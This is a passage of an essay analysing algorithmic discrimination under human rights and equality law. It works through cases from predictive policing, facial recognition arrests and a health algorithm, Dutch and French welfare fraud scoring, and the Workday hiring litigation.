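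*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses a simpler model mathematically. One officer visits one of two areas each day, the chance of visiting an area equals its share of past records, and the force records only the crime the officer finds. If the areas have equal crime rates, the long-run split of visits is random and on average matches the split in the initial records. If the rates differ even slightly, the officer eventually visits only the area with more crime. For example, if the chance of finding crime is 10% in one area and 11% in the other, a proportional split would send the officer to the second area on 52% of days, but in the model the officer eventually goes only there.

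They also applied the model to drug crime in Oakland, California. Estimated drug use would have justified sending 61% of patrols to the area with the most records and 39% to a randomly chosen area, but the model eventually sent every patrol to the first area. They propose discarding some of what patrols find, with a larger share discarded in places that patrols visit more often. In the example with the proportional rule, the police would keep 40% of the 120 new records from the first district and 60% of the 80 from the second, leaving 48 from each.

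The strength of these loops in practice is less clear. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore. Over that period, predictive policing was fairer and more accurate than hot spots policing, a simpler method that sends officers to areas with high recorded crime. But its bias grew faster, and in some simulations it sent more officers to white neighbourhoods. The paper also describes a field trial, published in 2018, that found no significant racial difference in arrests between days when an algorithm chose the patrol areas and days when analysts did. The trial did not examine long-term use. A claimant therefore needs evidence from the city concerned that a loop exists and that it works against a particular group.

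Hiring can produce a similar loop. As the *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019) explains, a model may favour a group whose members then do well in a workplace that suits them, and their success becomes training data for the next model.

A growing gap affects legal claims, even though growth alone does not make it a separate breach. Police stop more people in the over-patrolled district, and each of them can complain. Their complaints may also be harder to win, because the police can justify the stops with records that seem to show more crime there, even though the force's own practice produced those records.

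### Building on an earlier injustice

Even accurate data can carry an old injustice into a new decision. In *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, Hellman (2020) argues that people have a moral reason to avoid this. By her definition, someone compounds an injustice if they worsen its harm and take the injustice, or its immediate effects, as their reason for acting.

In one of her examples, a life insurer charges Amy more because she is a victim of domestic abuse, which makes her more likely to die. In another, an employer turns down Aliyah because she lacks skills that her badly funded school did not teach. In a third, Darnell's income is low because employers discriminated against him. A lender stops using income and instead lets a model rely on credit history, health and marital status. Discrimination at work may have affected all of these, so the new model may compound the same injustice.

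In the earlier example of managers who underrated women, more accurate data would remove the injustice. It would not help Aliyah, because the data about her skills is correct. Hellman expects cases like hers to become more important as companies collect better data.

Her claim is modest, because other reasons can outweigh the reason not to compound an injustice. She thinks the insurer should not charge Amy more, but she also thinks nobody has to stay with an abusive partner because he was once a victim himself. In hiring and lending, the principle may help only applicants who narrowly miss the standard.

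No human rights treaty forbids compounding injustice as such, but *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice* (Hellman, 2017) traces the idea to a 1969 American ruling against a seniority system that kept Black workers out of a company's better-paid jobs. The idea also gives a reason for the law on indirect discrimination.

Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, doubts that compounding is a separate wrong and thinks other concerns explain Hellman's examples. It is bad to make life harder for people who are already badly off through no fault of their own, and a society suffers when advantages fall along lines such as race. An insurer that holds abuse against the person who suffered it may also seem to accept the abuse.

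Eidelson tests the principle with the case of a prisoner who is denied early release because of a personality test. Child abuse shaped the prisoner's personality, but the state would have the same reason to use the test in a world without child abuse. In Eidelson's view, the state owes this prisoner only what it owes others who are equally badly off, equally responsible for their situation and equally dangerous. This view is convincing when applied to the test. It would be less convincing if the state had placed the prisoner with the family that abused him, but he could then complain that the state had failed to repair its own wrong. Hellman treats the duty to repair such wrongs separately.

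### Liberty: arrests after a false match

Police use face recognition to compare a picture of a suspect with a database of photographs. In 2019, police in New Jersey arrested a Black man after the software made a mistake. According to Ashwini K.P., he reportedly spent ten days in jail, and the authorities took almost a year to drop the case despite evidence that cleared him. By June 2026, more than a dozen wrongful arrests in recent years had been linked to the technology, according to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*.

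Recent British tests show how unequal the errors can be. The National Physical Laboratory (2025) evaluated the facial recognition software that police use to search the Police National Database for matches to a suspect's picture. Quinn reports in *ICO Demands "Urgent Clarity" on Police Facial Recognition Bias* that the false positive identification rate, the share of searches for people not in the database that still return a match, was 0.04% for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people.

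These rates apply to a lower setting of the software, and a match is only a lead that officers should check. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the government says it has since bought a new algorithm without statistically significant bias. But police forces had known about the problem. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, found that forces successfully lobbied to use the biased system after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects.

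The makeup of police photograph databases adds to the risk from unequal error rates. Ashwini K.P. points out that people of African descent are overrepresented in American databases, so the software has more chances to pick out an innocent Black person. She also cites a 2019 study in which 90% of people arrested through face recognition in Brazilian cities were of African descent. That figure is weaker evidence of biased software, because it includes correct matches and depends on where the police put their cameras.

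White people can also be victims of false facial recognition matches. In July 2025, US marshals arrested a 50-year-old woman named Lipps at gunpoint in Tennessee while she was babysitting four children, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake launches $10 million*. She spent nearly six months in jail. *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman who spent six months* (McConvey, 2026) reports her allegation that police in North Dakota treated the match as enough to justify an arrest and did not corroborate it.

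### Health: cost as a measure of need

In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues published a study of an algorithm that American health systems used to select patients for extra care. The algorithm predicted how much each patient's treatment would cost and used that to measure need. Less had been spent on Black patients because they had historically had less access to care. *Fulfilling the economic, social and cultural rights of people of African descent* (2024), by the UN Working Group of Experts on People of African Descent, explains that Black patients therefore had to be much sicker than white patients before the algorithm recommended them for extra care.

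The study estimated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. Obermeyer's team then worked with the developer on a version that predicted health as well as cost, which reduced the measured bias by 84%. This helps anyone claiming indirect discrimination, because it suggests that a less harmful alternative was available. In September 2022 the US Food and Drug Administration issued guidance that greatly widened the range of clinical software it planned to regulate. The UN Working Group of Experts on People of African Descent links this to growing concern about bias.

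The algorithm may have predicted costs accurately, but cost was a poor measure of illness. A patient could complain of unequal access to care without claiming a general right to a place in the programme. The convention on racial discrimination supports such a complaint because Article 5 requires equality before the law in the enjoyment of medical care.

### Work: a face check that locks the account

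Delivery companies sometimes make couriers take a selfie to prove who they are before they can work. Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier for Uber Eats in England, lost access to his account in 2021 after failed face checks. He claimed race discrimination, with support from Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission and a drivers' union. Uber said its checks included human review. The parties settled in 2024, so no tribunal decided whether the software had discriminated.

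Repeated checks turn a small error rate into a serious risk. Suppose the software wrongly rejects 0.1% of selfies from white couriers and 1% from Black couriers, and checks each courier 200 times a year. If the errors are independent, a white courier has an 18% chance of at least one wrongful rejection in a year, and a Black courier has an 87% chance. The harm is much greater if the company responds to a rejection by locking the courier out, which cuts off their income, than if it asks for a second photograph, which takes a minute.

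The same kind of failure can have much smaller consequences. Ashwini K.P. describes students of African descent, including in the Netherlands, who had to shine lights in their faces before software would recognise them and let them take an exam. If they could then sit the exam as normal, they lost little beyond some time and comfort, but their classmates did not have to use lights to be recognised.

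### When courts decide only one breach

A claimant who has lost liberty or privacy may not need to prove discrimination, and courts often leave undecided whether it occurred. In *Dudgeon*, the Strasbourg Court judged Northern Ireland's ban on sex between men only as a breach of the right to private life. A Dutch court likewise decided the case about SyRI, a system for detecting benefit fraud, on privacy grounds. The Strasbourg Court makes an exception when inequality is clear, which may explain why it ruled on discrimination in *Seydi*, the French racial profiling case.

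American face-recognition cases can also proceed without a discrimination claim. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky refused to dismiss a lawsuit by Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police had arrested for check fraud after a false match. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), the judge ruled that police may not arrest someone solely because of an uncorroborated AI conclusion. Osorio is suing for false arrest and malicious prosecution, and he can win on both without showing that the software makes more mistakes about some ethnic groups than others.

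The court has sensible reasons for this restraint. The claimant wins anyway, and the court avoids a technical dispute about error rates and the risk of a hasty finding of no discrimination that would hurt later claimants.

A claimant who wins on privacy alone may lose the remedy that matters most to others in the same group. Suppose a court rules that a police force breached the right to privacy because no law properly regulated its face searches. Parliament passes such a law, and the force resumes its searches with the same software. The force has complied with the judgment, but the software still returns false matches for Black people more than 100 times as often as for white people. If the court had also found discrimination, the state would have had to remove that disparity. Without that finding, the next Black claimant has to prove the disparity again, and any compensation is only for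 the loss of privacy.

A court can sometimes examine equality without deciding whether software is biased. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal in England ruled that South Wales Police had breached the right to privacy by using live facial recognition. It also found that the force had failed in its statutory duty to consider equality, because it had not done enough to check whether the software was biased by race or sex. Few legal systems have such a duty, but where one exists, it gives claimants part of what a discrimination ruling would.

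### The wider view from the United Nations

UN experts consider connections between rights that a court would rarely examine in one case. Ashwini K.P. treats discrimination in policing, education and health care as parts of systemic racism that reinforce one another. She links AI to Articles 2 and 26 of the Covenant, and also to its rights to life, liberty, privacy and equality before the courts and its ban on inhuman treatment.

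The UN Working Group of Experts on People of African Descent focuses on economic, social and cultural rights. It argues that the effects of AI are cumulative because each new use builds on earlier ones, and that racism in housing, health care and justice carries over into education and employment. The Working Group considers AI fundamentally neutral and attributes bias to the people who design and use it, whereas Ashwini K.P.'s report repeats Achiume's view that technology is never neutral. Both reports expect governments to prevent discriminatory results, so this disagreement makes little difference to a state's legal duties.

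Neither report measures how often one loss leads to another, and the UN Working Group of Experts on People of African Descent admits that it is not yet clear how AI affects access to housing. In *Artificial Intelligence & Human Rights*, Raso, Hilligoss and colleagues (2018) suggest comparing people's enjoyment of each right before and after an institution adopts a system. This would help separate harm that the algorithm causes from harm that already existed, and could also reveal improvements.

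### Does the lost benefit do all the moral work?

A sceptic could say that the loss of liberty, care or income is all that is wrong in these cases, and that calling them discrimination adds nothing. The Tennessee case supports this objection. Lipps spent nearly six months in jail, compared with ten days for the man in New Jersey, and her complaint is no less serious because she is white. A rule requiring police to corroborate every match could have protected them both.

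The objection is much weaker where nobody has a right to the benefit. An extra-care programme with limited places has to turn many patients away, and a white patient who narrowly misses the threshold may have no complaint. A Black patient with the same illnesses can object that she had to be sicker than a white patient to qualify. Without that comparison, her loss would be an ordinary result of having too few places. The decision wronged her because it was discriminatory, and losing the care makes that wrong much more serious.

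Discrimination adds less to the harm of a wrongful arrest, but it still adds some. Suppose two innocent men in different cities each spend ten days in jail after a false match. The first man's city uses software that makes mistakes equally often for everyone. In the second man's city, the police chose software they knew was far less reliable for Black people because it gave them more suspects. Both men lost ten days, but if the second man is Black, he can also object that the police knowingly put people like him at greater risk of wrongful arrest.

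This supports premise 5 in the sense that the two wrongs add up, with unequal treatment as one and the loss of liberty as the other. It does not show that together they are worse than their sum. The shared credit score does not show this either. Losing a loan, a flat and a job at once is worse than losing them years apart, but the extra harm comes from losing several benefits together, and it would be just as great for someone whose low score had nothing to do with a protected ground.

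## Welfare fraud scoring in the Netherlands and France

Welfare agencies pay benefits largely based on what people declare about their income and household. They can examine only some of these declarations closely, and agencies in the Netherlands and France have used scores and risk profiles to choose which ones. Four of these systems have led to official findings or litigation. The systems differ in how personal attributes came to affect who was checked and in how much people lost afterwards.

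### Nationality in the Dutch childcare benefits model

Dutch parents who work or study can claim an allowance for part of the cost of a nursery or childminder. The tax administration pays it in advance, using the parents' own estimates, and settles the final amount later. From 2013 it used a risk classification model, trained on earlier correct and incorrect claims, to score applications. Officials then manually reviewed the highest-scoring claims. Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines* found that these officials received no explanation of why a claim had scored high.

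One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In July 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. It also objected to how officials had searched for applicants of a particular nationality, in one case Ghanaian, when they suspected organised fraud. In 2018 the tax administration still held records of a second nationality for about 1.4 million people, although it should have deleted such records for Dutch citizens in 2014. The regulator fined the tax administration €2.75 million in December 2021.

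Premise 2 is easy to establish here because nationality was an input to the model, so a non-Dutch applicant could score higher than a Dutch one with an otherwise identical file. Applicants without Dutch nationality were mostly of foreign origin, although nationality is not the same as ethnic origin and the model counted a naturalised parent as Dutch. Amnesty concluded that the tax administration had engaged in racial profiling.

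In May 2022 the Dutch government acknowledged institutional racism in the tax administration. In September the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights reported that the administration's methods had disproportionately affected parents of foreign origin. It considered this enough for a strong presumption of discrimination, which the administration would have to rebut if a parent complained.

### How much of the harm came from the score

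A high score led only to a review, and the worst losses came from what officials did afterwards. They could stop an allowance while they waited for documents, and parents who could not prove that they had paid some small part of their own contribution often had to repay the whole year's allowance. Many owed tens of thousands of euros. If officials decided a parent had acted with intent or gross negligence, they also refused a normal payment plan. Parents lost homes and jobs. Authorities took more than a thousand children of affected parents into care, though how far the affair contributed to those decisions is disputed.

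The Council of State, the highest administrative court in such cases, upheld the all-or-nothing recovery rule until October 2019. In its December 2020 report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, a parliamentary committee found that the authorities had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. It blamed ministers and officials, but also parliament for the legislation and the administrative courts for their rulings. The government resigned in January 2021.

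A simple calculation separates the effect of the score from that of the recovery rule:

expected loss = chance of a review × chance that the review finds a fault × amount to repay

Suppose officials review the files of 4% of non-Dutch parents and 2% of Dutch parents, and find a fault in a quarter of the files they review in each group. The allowance is €12,000 a year, and the typical fault involves €400.

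| Recovery rule | Expected loss, non-Dutch parent | Expected loss, Dutch parent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repay the whole allowance | €120 | €60 | €60 |
| Repay only the €400 | €4 | €2 | €2 |

The unequal selection doubles non-Dutch parents' expected loss under either recovery rule. The harsh rule makes both groups' losses thirty times as large as the proportionate rule does, and the difference between the groups grows equally. If the tax administration had removed nationality from the model but kept the harsh rule, Dutch and non-Dutch parents could still have been ruined over a minor fault. A proportionate rule would have prevented most of the financial damage, but non-Dutch parents would still have faced twice as many reviews.

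This refines premise 5. The moral weight of two wrongs may be only their sum, but the money lost through unequal selection depends on how severe the consequences are. The example assumes that officials treated parents alike after selecting them, but the Institute's wider findings give some reason to doubt this.

The model also does not explain the whole scandal. In one well-known investigation, officials suspected a childminding agency in Eindhoven and stopped the allowances of more than 200 families who used it. Those families were suspected because of their choice of agency, so their losses are poor evidence about the model.

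The government first estimated that the affair had wronged about 26,000 parents. By 2025 it had recognised as victims more than 40,000 of the nearly 70,000 who had applied. Each recognised parent is entitled to at least €30,000, but many were still waiting for a decision on further losses. These totals include parents whom officials selected without using the model, so they do not measure how many the model harmed.

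### Student grants and home visits

Dutch students who live away from their parents can receive a larger grant than those who live at home. From 2012 the education agency DUO used a risk profile to help decide whose address to check. The profile was a set of rules that gave more points to students in vocational education, younger students and those who lived close to their parents. Staff then chose from the students with high scores, and inspectors visited the homes of those chosen. Students who failed the check had to repay the extra grant and usually pay a fine.

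The three criteria do not include migration background, but students with such a background are more often in vocational education and more often live near their parents. In 2023 Dutch journalists asked lawyers about clients whom DUO had accused, and about 97% of those clients had a migration background. This figure covers only students who went to a lawyer, so it may exaggerate the disparity. Later analysis with official statistics confirmed that DUO had selected students with a non-European migration background more often than others.

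The distance criterion has an obvious rationale, since students whose parents live nearby have less reason to rent a room and can more easily pretend to. That makes it suitable in the legal sense, but DUO also needed evidence that the profile detected enough abuse to justify its unequal effect. The Data Protection Authority concluded in November 2024 that the checks had no objective justification and were discriminatory and unlawful. By the Authority's count, DUO selected about 21,500 students for checks between 2013 and 2022 partly on the basis of the profile.

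DUO stopped using the profile in 2023. In March 2024 the education minister, Robbert Dijkgraaf, acknowledged indirect discrimination and apologised. His successor announced in November 2024 that the state would set aside €61 million to refund more than 10,000 students, including those who really had lived with their parents. This remedy is unusually broad because it reverses the results of the checks whether or not a fairer selection method would have caught the same students. However, it offers nothing to students who passed an inspection, because they had no repayment to recover, even though they went through the same unequal selection and an unwelcome search of their home.

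### The SyRI judgment

SyRI was a Dutch system for linking personal data from tax, benefits, employment and other authorities to find possible fraud. Authorities used it in selected neighbourhoods, many of them poor and with large migrant populations. The software checked the combined records against a risk model and flagged people or addresses that seemed to merit investigation. Several civil society organisations sued the state, which refused to disclose the risk model because people might then adapt their behaviour.

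On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the SyRI legislation breached Article 8 of the European Convention, the right to private life. It accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but found the system too opaque and the safeguards too weak for such a large interference with privacy. The judges noted that SyRI could make connections based on bias, for example against people with low incomes or an immigrant background. Without seeing the model and its indicators, they could not tell whether the state had dealt with that risk.

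The secrecy therefore helped the claimants' privacy case by making the interference harder to justify, but it left them without the evidence to prove discrimination. The court did not find a breach of Article 14. The state did not appeal, and SyRI ended. The judgment concerned only the SyRI legislation, and DUO went on using its risk profile for another three years.

### What the French score predicts

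France has 101 local family benefits funds, which pay family, housing, disability and minimum-income benefits to 13.8 million households. Their national body, the Caisse nationale des allocations familiales (CNAF), has used risk scores since the 2010s. In an October 2024 complaint, *Application instituting proceedings*, the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net and fourteen other organisations describe a monthly score between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability of an overpayment. For the version that CNAF developed in 2018, its analysts examined 4,360 variables and kept 41.

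CNAF introduced a new version of its model in January 2026. According to CNAF's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026), the model predicts whether a household has received at least €600 too much over at least six months. CNAF trained it on 12,000 files that inspectors had chosen at random, 18% of which contained such an overpayment. CNAF will keep the model unchanged for several years and will not retrain it on the checks it leads to. These choices avoid the feedback loop in the earlier example of two districts, where a model learned from uneven inspections.

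Most overpayments come from mistakes, so the score is also not strictly a fraud score. CNAF found fraud in only 7% of the checks that the score led to in 2024. CNAF aims the model at overpayments rather than underpayments because, it says, 60% of overpayments remain uncorrected after two years, compared with 10% of underpayments. Checks can still benefit a household, since a quarter of the money that CNAF's checks corrected in 2024 was owed to recipients.

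The model is a logistic regression, in which each feature multiplies the odds of an overpayment by a fixed number, its odds ratio:

odds = starting odds × odds ratio 1 × odds ratio 2 × …

An odds ratio above 1 raises the score, and one below 1 lowers it. La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations*, a brief of 30 January 2026, lists many of the published ratios. Suppose a household starts with a 5% probability (odds of about 0.053), and its file records a partner without work (1.3), average monthly benefits of €200 to €1,400 (1.5) and more than €250 a month of *prime d'activité*, a benefit that tops up low wages (2.7). Together these ratios multiply the odds by about 5.3, raising the probability to 22%.

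These ratios come from the model's first formula, which covers months before March 2025, when France extended pre-filled income declarations to most of the country. CNAF uses a second formula with 11 variables for later months, and combines the two scores until it drops the first formula in March 2027. The amount of *prime d'activité* has a large effect in both formulas. Having a child over 19 multiplies the odds by 1.5 in the first formula and 2.1 in the second.

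### Groups with high scores

Amnesty International's *France* (2024) quotes the organisation's secretary general, Agnès Callamard, as saying that the system treats disabled people, single parents and people in poverty "with suspicion". The current model does not use all of these characteristics directly. CNAF left out nationality, sex, address, past checks and how often people contact their fund. It considered disability benefits, but they were dropped during statistical selection.

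Leaving these variables out did not equalise the scores. In October 2025 CNAF's own statisticians compared the highest-scoring 5% of households with all recipients in 2024, for both the old model and the new one. According to La Quadrature du Net's account of the study, single parents, especially single women, were over-represented in the high-scoring group, as were households with a non-EU national, unemployed people and recipients of an allowance for disabled children. The new model had no variable for sex or nationality, so other variables must have produced the disparities for single women and foreign nationals.

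CNAF disputes that the study is reliable or significant evidence of discrimination. The claimants reply that it covered every recipient, so a bad sample cannot explain the result. However, the 5% in the study is a larger group than the households CNAF checks. The 166,000 score-led checks in 2024 amount to about 1.2% of households. The claimants reasonably argue that the disparities are very unlikely to vanish in this smaller group, but figures for the households checked would show whether they do.

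The study shows unequal selection, which is enough to raise a claim of indirect discrimination, but a court would also want the false positive rate for each group.

### The two discrimination claims

French law protects more grounds than the EU directives, including family situation and "particular vulnerability" resulting from a person's economic situation. This allows the claimants to argue that the system discriminates on the basis of poverty itself. In case 498440, they ask the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to annul CNAF's refusal to withdraw the system.

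The claimants base their case for indirect discrimination mainly on the over-representation study and an admission by CNAF. In its January 2026 defence, quoted by La Quadrature du Net, CNAF wrote that the targeting tends "by construction" to affect low-income households more than better-off ones. It added that the model targets households without any resources less, which corrects the idea that scores simply rise with poverty. CNAF also argued that random selection or selection by amount would distribute checks differently, but this does little to defend the system because the claimants want a different distribution.

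The claimants argue that the model discriminates directly because, whenever a protected criterion has an odds ratio above 1, it treats people with that attribute less favourably. CNAF answers that facts such as family composition are indispensable for calculating benefits. The claimants accept that use, but say it does not justify using the same facts to choose whom to inspect.

The claimants have the better argument on this distinction. Using a child's age to calculate how much a family receives does not disadvantage the family, but an inspection does, because it takes up the family's time and requires it to open its finances, and sometimes its home, to officials. CNAF's point matters more at the next stage, where it helps explain why the variable predicts errors.

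The claim of direct discrimination is weaker for some variables than for others. Having a child over 19 is plainly a fact about a family. But the claimants also classify a recent change in self-employed work as economic vulnerability, and many people who become self-employed are not poor. In another of the coalition's briefs, La Quadrature du Net argues that targeting single-parent families is direct sex discrimination. Cases that require a proxy to be inseparable from the protected attribute give this argument limited support, because some single parents are men, and the disparity fits indirect sex discrimination better.

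The parties also disagree about whether a high score is significant treatment in itself. CNAF's *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l’algorithme d’appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026) emphasises that a person decides whether to open a check and that fewer than 1% of all checks rely on the model. However, most checks are automated data comparisons, and the model accounts for 46% of on-site inspections, the most intrusive kind. According to minutes that the claimants quote, inspectors check almost every file in the top 1% of scores because their lists are in order of score.

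A correctly paid household that CNAF inspects keeps its benefits and loses mainly time and privacy, so its complaint is a fairly close test of premise 4. Unlike the engineer whose lower score changed nothing, the household at least went through an inspection that a household with a lower score might have avoided.

### CNAF's justification and the alternatives

CNAF keeps a sensitive variable only if the benefit rules can explain its link to overpayments. Sex failed this test because no benefit depends on it, and address also failed. Nationality could have passed, since foreign nationals face special conditions, but CNAF removed it because it is particularly sensitive.

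The rule is stricter than one that allows any correlation that improves accuracy, and is similar to Kelly-Lyth's proposal that employers should explain why a feature matters. Such an explanation shows that the model is suitable, but to show that it is also necessary, CNAF has to compare it with the alternatives.

To justify the unequal burden, CNAF would need to show how many more households with a large overpayment it finds with its model than it would with random checks. If the 18% rate still held, 166,000 random checks would cover about 30,000 such households. That rate predates the pre-filled declarations, so the present figure is probably lower for both methods. The claimants say that CNAF's own statistics show the model is ineffective compared with other kinds of checks.

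The November 2025 minutes of CNAF's ethics committee record a warning that a debate about random checks would be hard to avoid (CNAF, 2025). They also cite the Council of Europe's calls since 2017 to abandon targeting models, which would mean selecting people at random or justifying the targeting very rigorously. Purely random checks would waste more inspections on households with simple, stable incomes. A reasonable compromise could be to restrict the model to variables that add a lot of accuracy and to select some households at random.

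Preventing errors may be better than either. CNAF expects pre-filled declarations to reduce overpayments considerably, and this protects households regardless of their risk scores. But CNAF plans to use some of the inspectors' freed time for more checks selected by score. A court could accept that the aim is legitimate and still ask why CNAF needs more of these checks once errors have fallen.

### The case before the Conseil d'État

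The Défenseur des droits, the French rights watchdog, sent the court its opinion in October 2025. According to La Quadrature du Net (2026), the opinion confirmed serious discrimination. CNAF published the source code of the new model on 15 January 2026, after years of refusing to release the version in use. By then the coalition had grown to 25 organisations. They want the Conseil d'État to refer the case to the EU's Court of Justice so that a ruling would apply across Europe.

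The published code gave the claimants the ratios for the model in use since January 2026, but they are challenging a refusal from September 2024, when the 2018 model was running. At the end of January 2026 they were still asking for the 2018 model's variables. Their latest brief therefore adds a fallback request. If the judges find the original refusal lawful, the claimants ask them to abolish the system from January 2026 because of the new model.

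The claimants expected a public hearing in spring 2026. No judgment or reference to the EU court appears to have been published by early December. The Conseil d’État (2026) does not mention the case in its summary of notable rulings from 16 July to 31 August, but that summary is selective. The French allegations still rest on the published model, CNAF's internal study and the watchdog's opinion, whereas Dutch authorities have made formal findings about the childcare model and DUO.

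| System | Attribute or proxy | Treatment | Justification offered | Other right affected | Official finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch childcare benefits | Nationality as an input | Manual review, sometimes followed by stopped payments and full recovery | Preventing errors and fraud | Property, family life and data protection | Data Protection Authority found discrimination; Institute for Human Rights found a strong presumption of it |
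| DUO student grants | Type of education, age and distance from parents as proxies for migration background | Home visits, repayments and fines | Preventing abuse of the larger grant | Private life and property | Minister admitted indirect discrimination; Data Protection Authority found the checks discriminatory and unlawful |
| SyRI | Undisclosed indicators; use in poorer neighbourhoods | Linking of personal records and risk reports | Detecting fraud | Private life | District court found a breach of Article 8 but not of Article 14 |
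| CNAF family benefits | Family and economic circumstances as inputs; alleged indirect effects by sex and nationality | Document checks and on-site inspections | Correcting overpayments, with variables linked to benefit rules | Private life and data protection | Défenseur des droits confirmed discrimination, according to the claimants; no known judgment |

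## Who is responsible, and how a breach is proved and remedied

Public authorities ran all four welfare systems, so the systems' decisions counted as acts of the state. A bank or an employer, however, is largely right to say that it cannot breach a human rights treaty it never signed. A woman whose bank gives her a lower rating because of her sex cannot take the bank to the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints only against states.

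### The state's duty and the company's

She may still have a complaint against the state. Article 2 of the convention on racial discrimination requires each state to prohibit and end racial discrimination "by any persons, group or organization". The convention on discrimination against women imposes a similar duty and explicitly mentions enterprises. In *Danilenkov and Others v. Russia* (2009), a private port company in Kaliningrad had moved union members to worse-paid teams after a strike, and the Russian civil courts had refused to examine their discrimination claim. The Strasbourg Court also held the state responsible, finding that Russia had breached Article 14 by failing to give the workers effective legal protection.

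States usually meet this duty by passing equality statutes that bind private employers, landlords and lenders. The Finnish tribunal relied on such a statute to stop Svea Ekonomi from using its credit score, and the Dutch institute relied on one when it ruled against Meta. Within the scope of EU law, people can sometimes rely on the Charter against private parties as well. In *Cresco*, the Good Friday case, the EU's Court of Justice applied Article 21 directly to a private employer.

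These statutes leave gaps. The EU directives, for example, do not prohibit a lender from charging customers more because of their religion. Where national law does not prohibit it either, those customers can complain only that the state failed to protect them.

Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, companies should respect human rights wherever they operate, even if local law does not require it. They should check what harm their business may do, act on what they find, and help repair harm they cause or contribute to. This could apply to a developer that has never dealt with the people its model scores. But the principles create no new legal obligations, and nobody can sue a company for ignoring them unless a statute or contract makes them binding.

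*Ali on the Right to a Fair Algorithm* (Solum, 2026) reproduces the abstract of an October 2026 paper by Duha Ali on how far existing law can enforce promises such as non-discrimination, transparency and human oversight. Ali relies mainly on American law, where disparate-impact doctrine can enforce the promise of non-discrimination and people can sue under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Housing Act. Ali considers the promise of transparency and human oversight unrealised, and discusses *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which Wisconsin's highest court let judges consider COMPAS scores at sentencing although the formula was secret. To narrow the remaining gap, Ali looks to contracts with software vendors, tort law, industry certification and company directors' duty of oversight.

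Some of these tools would do little for a person whom a model has disadvantaged. If a vendor promises an employer that it will test for bias and then does not, the employer can sue, but a rejected applicant usually cannot. Directors owe their duty of oversight to the company, so shareholders normally enforce it. The statutes are more useful because they let the claimant sue, but federal agencies are abandoning disparate impact, so claimants have to bring more of these cases themselves.

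### Developer and deployer

Suppose a delivery company buys face-recognition software to check its couriers' identities, and the software often fails to recognise Black couriers. The developer and the delivery company each control part of the harm. The developer chose the training photographs and could have measured the error rates. The delivery company decides how often to check each courier and whether a failed check leads to a second photograph or a locked account.

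Equality law usually holds the deployer responsible first, because the deployer refuses the job or locks the account. Discrimination requires no bad intent, so the deployer cannot excuse itself by saying it did not know how the software worked. But a small employer cannot retrain a model it has bought, and the same model may be ranking applicants for thousands of other employers.

*Mobley v. Workday* is testing whether job applicants can sue the developer of screening software instead of the employers that use it. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) describes how Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that screened applicants with Workday's software. All of them rejected him, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers.

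Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which covers employment, counts "any agent" of an employer as an employer. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the intentional-discrimination claims against Workday but let the disparate-impact claims continue on the theory that employers had delegated part of their hiring to the company. She reasoned that the software recommended some candidates and rejected others, so it did more than apply the employers' criteria in "a rote way". On Chang's reading, a vendor that only supplied a database and scored no one would not be an agent.

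A vendor can reply that an agent is someone the employer controls, and that no employer controls a model it cannot inspect. Chang answers that employers keep the right of control because they can switch features off, override results or end the contract. Agency law, on Chang's account, does not require them to use that right. This reading of agency law is persuasive, but an employer who cannot see why the software rejected someone will rarely know which results to override. Chang also argues that the theory survives even though the federal government has withdrawn its guidance on AI in hiring, because the theory depends on the wording of the statute.

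In May 2025 Judge Lin provisionally let other applicants aged 40 or over join the case in a nationwide claim of age discrimination. In March 2026 she rejected Workday's argument that federal age-discrimination law does not protect job applicants from disparate impact (HR Dive, 2026). According to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*, she later allowed claims under California law because Workday has its headquarters there. Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* adds that she accepted new allegations that the software discriminates by disability, using signs of illness such as career breaks and medical leave as a proxy. She struck out a theory that treated Workday as a direct employer, because it went beyond the changes to the complaint she had permitted.

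On 10 November 2026 Workday asked her not to certify the case as a class action and to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) quotes Workday calling itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday argues that each customer switches on and configures the features and recruiters decide whom to reject, so a court could judge agency only job by job. The hearing is set for 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

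Workday's argument is good if the results depend mainly on how each employer sets up the software. But if the scoring model itself marks down older applicants, the fault has a single source, and courts hearing separate lawsuits against hundreds of employers would have to examine the same model each time.

*Ein neues Gesetz für gestern* (Lorch and Streitbörger, 2026) criticises a draft reform of Germany's General Equal Treatment Act for leaving out algorithmic discrimination. Under the existing Act, a rejected applicant can claim compensation from the employer, who may then try to recover the money from the developer under their contract. The applicant has no contract with the developer and cannot use the Act to make the developer fix a model that other employers still use.

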